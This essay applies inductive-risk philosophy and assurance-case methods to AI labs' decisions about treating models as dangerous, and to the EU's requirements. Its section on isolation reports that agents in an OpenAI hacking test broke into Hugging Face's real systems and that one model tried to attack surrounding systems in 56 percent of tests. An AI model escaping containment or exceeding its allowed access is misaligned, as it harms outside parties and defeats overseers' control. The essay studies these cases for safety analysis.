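In 1953 the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that how much evidence a scientist needs before accepting a hypothesis depends on how bad a mistake would be. Evidence never completely proves a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. Rudner thought people should want much stronger evidence that a drug does not contain a lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis inductive risk.

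Heather Douglas argued in 2000 that scientists also face this risk earlier, while they are still collecting data. Between 1978 and 1990, pathologists examined the same set of rat liver slides three times and counted different numbers of tumours. The slides came from a study of dioxin, an industrial pollutant. Some were borderline, and a pathologist who counts borderline cases as tumours makes dioxin look more dangerous. Douglas thinks scientists may consider the consequences of each kind of error when they make such choices, but must not treat their hopes for a result as evidence for it.

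Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner in 1956 that scientists need not accept or reject hypotheses. They could report probabilities and let other people decide what to do. A doctor vaccinating a child against polio needs more assurance that the vaccine is safe than a vet vaccinating a monkey does, so no single verdict on the vaccine would suit both. Jeffrey was right that a probability would be more useful to them than a verdict, but the probability would still depend on choices like the pathologists'. Similarly, when a model completes a dangerous task only after a hint, AI testers have to choose whether to count it as capable of the task. They could publish results both with and without hints, so readers can see how much the choice matters.

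### When a precaution pays

Suppose a precaution costs 1 and would prevent a loss of 100. By the same arithmetic as for lowering the reservoir at Marta's dam, it is worth taking if the probability of the loss is above 1 percent. Across 50 such cases, each with a 2 percent probability of loss, the precautions would cost 50 in total and prevent one loss of 100 on average. Even without the precautions, there is a 36 percent chance that none of the 50 losses would have happened, so 50 false alarms in a row are only weak evidence of too much caution. If the precaution worked only half the time, the threshold would rise to 2 percent.

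A company may require a higher probability of harm than the public does before taking a precaution, because other people would bear much of the loss. Suppose a precaution costs the company 1 unit of money and would prevent a loss of 100, of which only 10 would fall on the company. The precaution would save the company money only if the probability of the loss was above 10 percent. At 5 percent, the public should want the precaution and the company would not, even if they agreed on every fact about the danger.

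The rule leads to strange decisions when the possible loss is enormous. If the loss were a trillion times as large as the burden of the precaution, the precaution would be worth taking at any probability above one in a trillion, and nobody can reliably tell such a probability from zero. In a story by Nick Bostrom, a mugger who has forgotten his weapon gets a man's wallet by promising him an astronomically large reward. The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon proposed treating any probability below 1 in 10,000 as zero, which would let the man keep his wallet. But if 1,000 companies each took a separate 1 in 20,000 risk of destroying the world, each company could ignore its own risk under Buffon's rule, although the total risk would be about 5 percent. The problem of tiny probabilities matters less for the decisions that AI companies have published, since the companies were unsure whether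 their models already had the dangerous abilities.

Precautions can also cause harm. Japan shut down its nuclear reactors after the Fukushima accident in 2011, which made electricity more expensive. Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi estimated in 2019 that the higher prices killed more people than the accident did, because people heated their homes less. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that a strict precautionary principle, which forbids anything that might do serious harm, would forbid many precautions too. A decision-maker can avoid this problem by comparing the risks of acting with the risks of waiting. If the precaution in the example also had a 0.5 percent chance of causing a different loss of 100, the threshold for taking it would rise from 1 to 1.5 percent.

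### Treating a model as dangerous without proof

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is an internal policy that links a model's abilities to the safeguards it needs. In biology and chemistry, a model counts as "High" if it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. In July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which can carry out tasks on a computer. According to the *ChatGPT agent system card*, the company had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice in this way, but treated it as High and turned on the safeguards as a precaution. It did the same with gpt-5-thinking. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a group that works to prevent nuclear and biological attacks, praised the decision in *Risky Business* as an example for other developers.

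AI Lab Watch's *ChatGPT Agent* points out that the model did about as well on tests of dangerous abilities as earlier models such as o3. OpenAI therefore seems to have changed how much evidence it required more than it discovered a new ability. The decision also led the company to rely on safeguards for the first time when arguing that a model was safe. It had previously argued that its models could not do much harm. The most direct evidence for lowering the rating would be a trial in which novices who used the model did no better at harmless laboratory work than novices who did not.

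A year later, OpenAI had to make a similar decision about hacking. On 7 August 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that its upcoming model Astra had reached the Critical level, the one above High. A Critical model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems given only a goal. OpenAI had not concluded that Astra could do either, but it planned as though Astra could and paused any internal work with the model if that work did not meet stricter security rules. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards.

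"Cannot rule out" is a vague way to state a probability. Nobody can completely rule out that a model has some ability, so the phrase must mean that the chance is too high to ignore. OpenAI gave no figure, so outsiders could not tell whether it meant 2 percent or 60 percent. Rudner's point applies here too, because a company has to decide how unlikely an ability must be before ruling it out. Publishing the threshold would let others judge whether it was strict enough.

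The August precautions also gave OpenAI time to collect better evidence. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published 25 days later, explains why the company came to believe that Astra was Critical. Astra got a perfect score on an existing hacking test, but OpenAI worried that the answers might have been in its training data, so it built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. Astra did much better on the new test than the earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol and found two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led assessments, it found and exploited unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and a well-protected operating system.

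The previously unknown flaws are the strongest part of this evidence, because Astra could not have memorised them from earlier reports. OpenAI still had to generalise from a few products to the "many" systems in its definition. If Astra repeatedly failed on other kinds of well-protected systems, that would be a reason to reconsider the rating, but the results so far justify treating the ability as real.

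OpenAI then had to decide whether its safeguards were good enough to release Astra. Wrongly judging them adequate could be much worse than wrongly judging them inadequate. In tests with prompts designed to get around its training, Astra refused 91.5 percent of forbidden hacking requests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each of an attacker's attempts independently had an 8.5 percent chance of success, the attacker would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once in eight attempts. OpenAI also uses separate filters, monitors accounts and limits who can use Astra's most advanced hacking abilities, so the 91.5 percent doesn't measure the whole defence. It expected these measures to slow some legitimate security work, including finding and fixing flaws before attackers used them.

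### Anthropic's two thresholds

Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 reports that the company released the model with stronger safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would help someone make a biological or similar weapon. Anthropic has since set separate thresholds for help with known chemical and biological weapons (CB-1) and help with new ones (CB-2). In July 2026, it treated Claude Opus 5 as having CB-1 abilities but not CB-2. It later made the same assumption about Claude Sonnet 5.5 and gave that model the same protections as Opus 5.

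Anthropic judged that its more capable model, Mythos 5, had probably not crossed the CB-2 threshold, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help attackers who already had plenty of resources, so its judgment about CB-2 was not a finding that the model was safe from misuse.

At the lower threshold, CB-1, Anthropic acts as though a model has the ability if it might have it. At the higher threshold, CB-2, it seems to have acted on its best judgement that the model probably did not have the ability. This looks backwards, because a new weapon could kill far more people, so precautions against it should require less evidence. Anthropic could reply that the stronger CB-2 precautions cost much more, and that its existing CB-1 safeguards would also hinder someone trying to make a new weapon. Outsiders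 could not assess that reply without knowing how much those safeguards reduce the CB-2 risk.

They would also need to know how good the evidence against CB-2 is. The CB-2 question is whether a model could replace the rare experts a well-resourced team would need to develop a new weapon. MCNAIR, an outside group, reviewed Anthropic's decision about the later model Mythos 5.1 and found that, for CB-2, it rested mostly on red-teaming. People had tried to use the model for such work and found its judgement and ideas lacking. These failures are evidence, but people better at using the model might have succeeded. One clear success by a team that could not have managed without the model would outweigh many such failures.

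*RSP Evaluations*, a set of notes on Anthropic's safety policy, explains that the version adopted in February 2026 relies less on thresholds and more on an overall judgement of risk, which the company publishes in regular Risk Reports. An overall judgement can take account of a model that falls just short of a threshold, but outsiders will find it harder to say that Anthropic has broken its own rules.

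### How a safety argument states its assumptions

Engineers in aviation, railways and the oil industry often argue that a system is safe using an assurance case, or safety case. This is a structured argument that links a main claim, such as "this aircraft is safe to fly", to the evidence for it. *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2022) discusses a small example by the NASA engineer Michael Holloway, in which a teenager called Jon wants to convince his father that his friend Tim is a safe driver. Jon argues that Tim meets the legal requirements, has never had an accident, is known for driving safely, and has nothing going on in his life that would make him drive worse than usual.

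Jon's father might check all four claims and still wonder whether they are enough. Tim may never have driven at night, for example. In Bloomfield and Rushby's method, Assurance 2.0, Jon would have to state that the four claims are enough as a separate "side-claim" and support it with its own evidence. Bloomfield and Rushby require this because unstated assumptions about what is relevant or complete are a common source of doubt.

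Engineers then look for reasons to doubt the argument. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) covers both undercutting and rebutting reasons. If the argument is that Tim can drive safely, an undercutting reason is that he got his licence only last week, and a rebutting one is that he has been drinking. The paper requires engineers to keep looking until they are confident that no credible new information would change their decision. They record any remaining doubts, such as the chance that an aircraft built to survive two faults will have three, and estimate how likely and how harmful each would be.

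This standard is hard for AI developers to meet. An engineer who designs a valve can explain why it should close. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that machine-learning systems may lack the kind of design that could provide such reasons, so a developer may have little to rely on except tests of the system's behavior. In *A Primer on Argument Assessment*, Holloway and Wasson (2021) use a less demanding standard, asking whether an argument justifies belief "to the required standard of confidence". Like Rudner, they leave room for a stricter standard where a mistake would be worse.

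### When the assumption of isolation failed

A company that tests a dangerous ability usually relies on the argument that the model might try something harmful but can only reach the test environment, so nobody outside will suffer. This argument failed for OpenAI in July 2026, when agents in a hacking test broke into Hugging Face's real systems. The test was a precaution meant to find out how dangerous the models were, and it harmed a company that had nothing to do with it.

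An analyst could easily have underestimated this risk by treating its causes as independent. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a model under test will try to attack systems outside the test, and a 1 percent chance that the isolation has a gap. Multiplying these gives a 0.1 percent chance of a breach. But a model that is good at attacking computers is also good at finding gaps, so isolation is least reliable for the models that most need it. If the model got out in 30 percent of the cases where it tried, the chance of a breach would be 3 percent, 30 times as high.

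OpenAI believes that the safeguards it used for customers at the time would have prevented the breach, which suggests that the test ran without them. Testers often remove these safeguards to see everything a model can do, so the test environment's isolation has to contain the model without them. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI later made its test environments more isolated and deactivated an unnamed model that had played a key role in the breach. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites the breach and the early evidence about Astra as reasons to strengthen safeguards throughout training. The company had already paused some training for two weeks and held back certain larger training runs for longer.

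The company also built a test based on the breach, to see whether models would attack the surrounding systems instead of doing an extremely hard task. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted an attack in 56 percent of the tests that simulated the original conditions, and Astra never did. This is a large improvement, but it does not rule out an attack by Astra. If there had been 100 tests, a model that attempted an attack 3 percent of the time would have had about a 5 percent chance of attempting none. Astra might also behave differently in situations that nobody thought to test.

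For Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low". It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after recent disclosures about how models had behaved in hacking tests. The estimate moved in the right direction, because doubt about a reassuring argument raises the overall risk estimate, as with the collider reports.

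### Whether to put a number on confidence

Some engineers try to calculate how confident people should be in a safety case from their confidence in its parts. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) tried this on a small part of an argument that an AI system does not pose an unacceptable risk of cyberattacks. That part had seven components, all of which had to hold. To be 95 percent confident in the conclusion, they needed to be 99.3 percent confident in each component, since 0.993 to the seventh power is about 0.95. They thought such confidence about future events would be very hard to reach, and a complete safety case would have many more components.

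Multiplying confidence levels works for a chain in which every step has to succeed, but it can give far too low a result when several pieces of evidence support the same claim. Bloomfield and Rushby used to recommend it but no longer do for most cases. *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) describes a newer method, in which the calculation depends on how the pieces of evidence fit together. For example, engineers might be 95 percent confident from testing that a program contains no unreachable code, and 90 percent confident from an automatic analysis. If the two checks fail independently, the chance that both are wrong is 5 percent of 10 percent, or 0.5 percent, so confidence rises to 99.5 percent.

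But if the engineers are only 90 percent confident that the checks are independent, Bloomfield and Rushby multiply 99.5 percent by 0.9 and get about 89.5 percent. That seems too low, because testing alone gave 95 percent, and adding a second check should not make anyone less confident. If the engineers doubt only the independence of the checks, their confidence should stay at 95 percent even when the second check adds nothing. Averaging 99.5 and 95 percent with weights of 0.9 and 0.1 gives about 99 percent. The 89.5 percent figure makes sense only if the doubt also affects whether either check supports the claim at all.

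Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, examined 12 methods and found cases where nine of them gave implausible results. The other three lacked a suitable example to test. In one case, engineers had good evidence that they had dealt with 20 hazards and strong evidence that they had failed to deal with another. The method still gave the claim of safety a support of 0.765 out of 1, because the good evidence outweighed the bad. When Graydon and Holloway described 19 of the well-handled hazards as a single hazard, the support fell to 0.079, although neither the system nor the evidence had changed.

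In another case, they lowered from 85 to 0.1 percent the confidence that the engineers had found all the hazards, and confidence that the system was safe fell only from about 89 to 86 percent. Bloomfield and Rushby reply that they would reject this argument before any calculation, because their method applies numbers only to arguments already judged sound. Even if someone did the calculation, multiplying by 0.1 percent would bring the confidence close to zero.

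This reply deals with the particular examples, but it relies on people to notice weak claims at the earlier stage. Graydon and Holloway also wanted evidence that different assessors would get similar numbers, and that systems with higher scores would have fewer accidents. They found only thin evidence for the 12 methods, including an experiment with 31 students and a survey of 21 experts. They concluded that nobody should rely on such methods when deciding whether to put a dangerous system into service. Many practitioners also distrust these methods. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes an alternative, which is to count how many known objections people have resolved. Resolving eight out of ten would not mean an 80 percent chance of safety, since one of the two remaining objections might be fatal.

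Refusing to use numbers has risks too. Bloomfield and Rushby mention that people understood the phrase "fair chance" in different ways before the failed American-backed invasion of Cuba at the Bay of Pigs in 1961. But they also mention the *Challenger* launch, where managers trusted precise risk estimates over the engineers' worries. Numbers seem most useful for comparing parts of an argument and finding where more evidence would help. Someone who reports a number as a measured level of safety is claiming much more than the evidence supports.

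Bloomfield and Rushby also allow for the chance that the safety argument is wrong, using the same weighted average as Ord and colleagues. If the risk of a catastrophe is 1 percent when the argument is unsound, a company would need to be at least 99.9 percent confident in the argument to reduce the overall risk to 1 in 100,000. Few arguments about a new kind of AI system could justify that much confidence, so the company would usually do better to reduce the risk that remains if the argument is unsound, for instance by limiting who can use the system or making it easy to withdraw.

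### What the European Union requires

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, which include large-scale threats to public safety. The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, describes one way to do this. Signing it is voluntary, but companies that do not sign must still show that they comply with the law. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine companies up to 3 percent of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

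A company that signs the code's safety chapter must always consider four kinds of risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. For each, it has to write scenarios, use up-to-date methods to model how the harm could happen, and estimate how likely and how severe it would be. The estimate can be in numbers or in words, such as "low". The company also has to leave a safety margin for weaknesses in its evidence, such as the chance that testers missed some of what the model could do.

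The company must justify its standard for an acceptable risk, but it still chooses that standard itself, even though other people would bear much of the loss. Before release, it sends the Commission's AI Office its results, its reasons for going ahead, and an explanation of its assumptions and uncertainties about how people will use the model. The public may see only a summary, which would not fully meet Narayanan and Kapoor's demand for a public justification, even if they accepted the company's estimates.

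The company must also describe foreseeable conditions under which its reasons for going ahead would no longer hold. This is more useful than saying only that the assessment is uncertain, because it commits the company in advance to what would change its mind. For example, if the company relied on test environments staying isolated, a breach like the one at Hugging Face would require it to reconsider its assessment and update its report.
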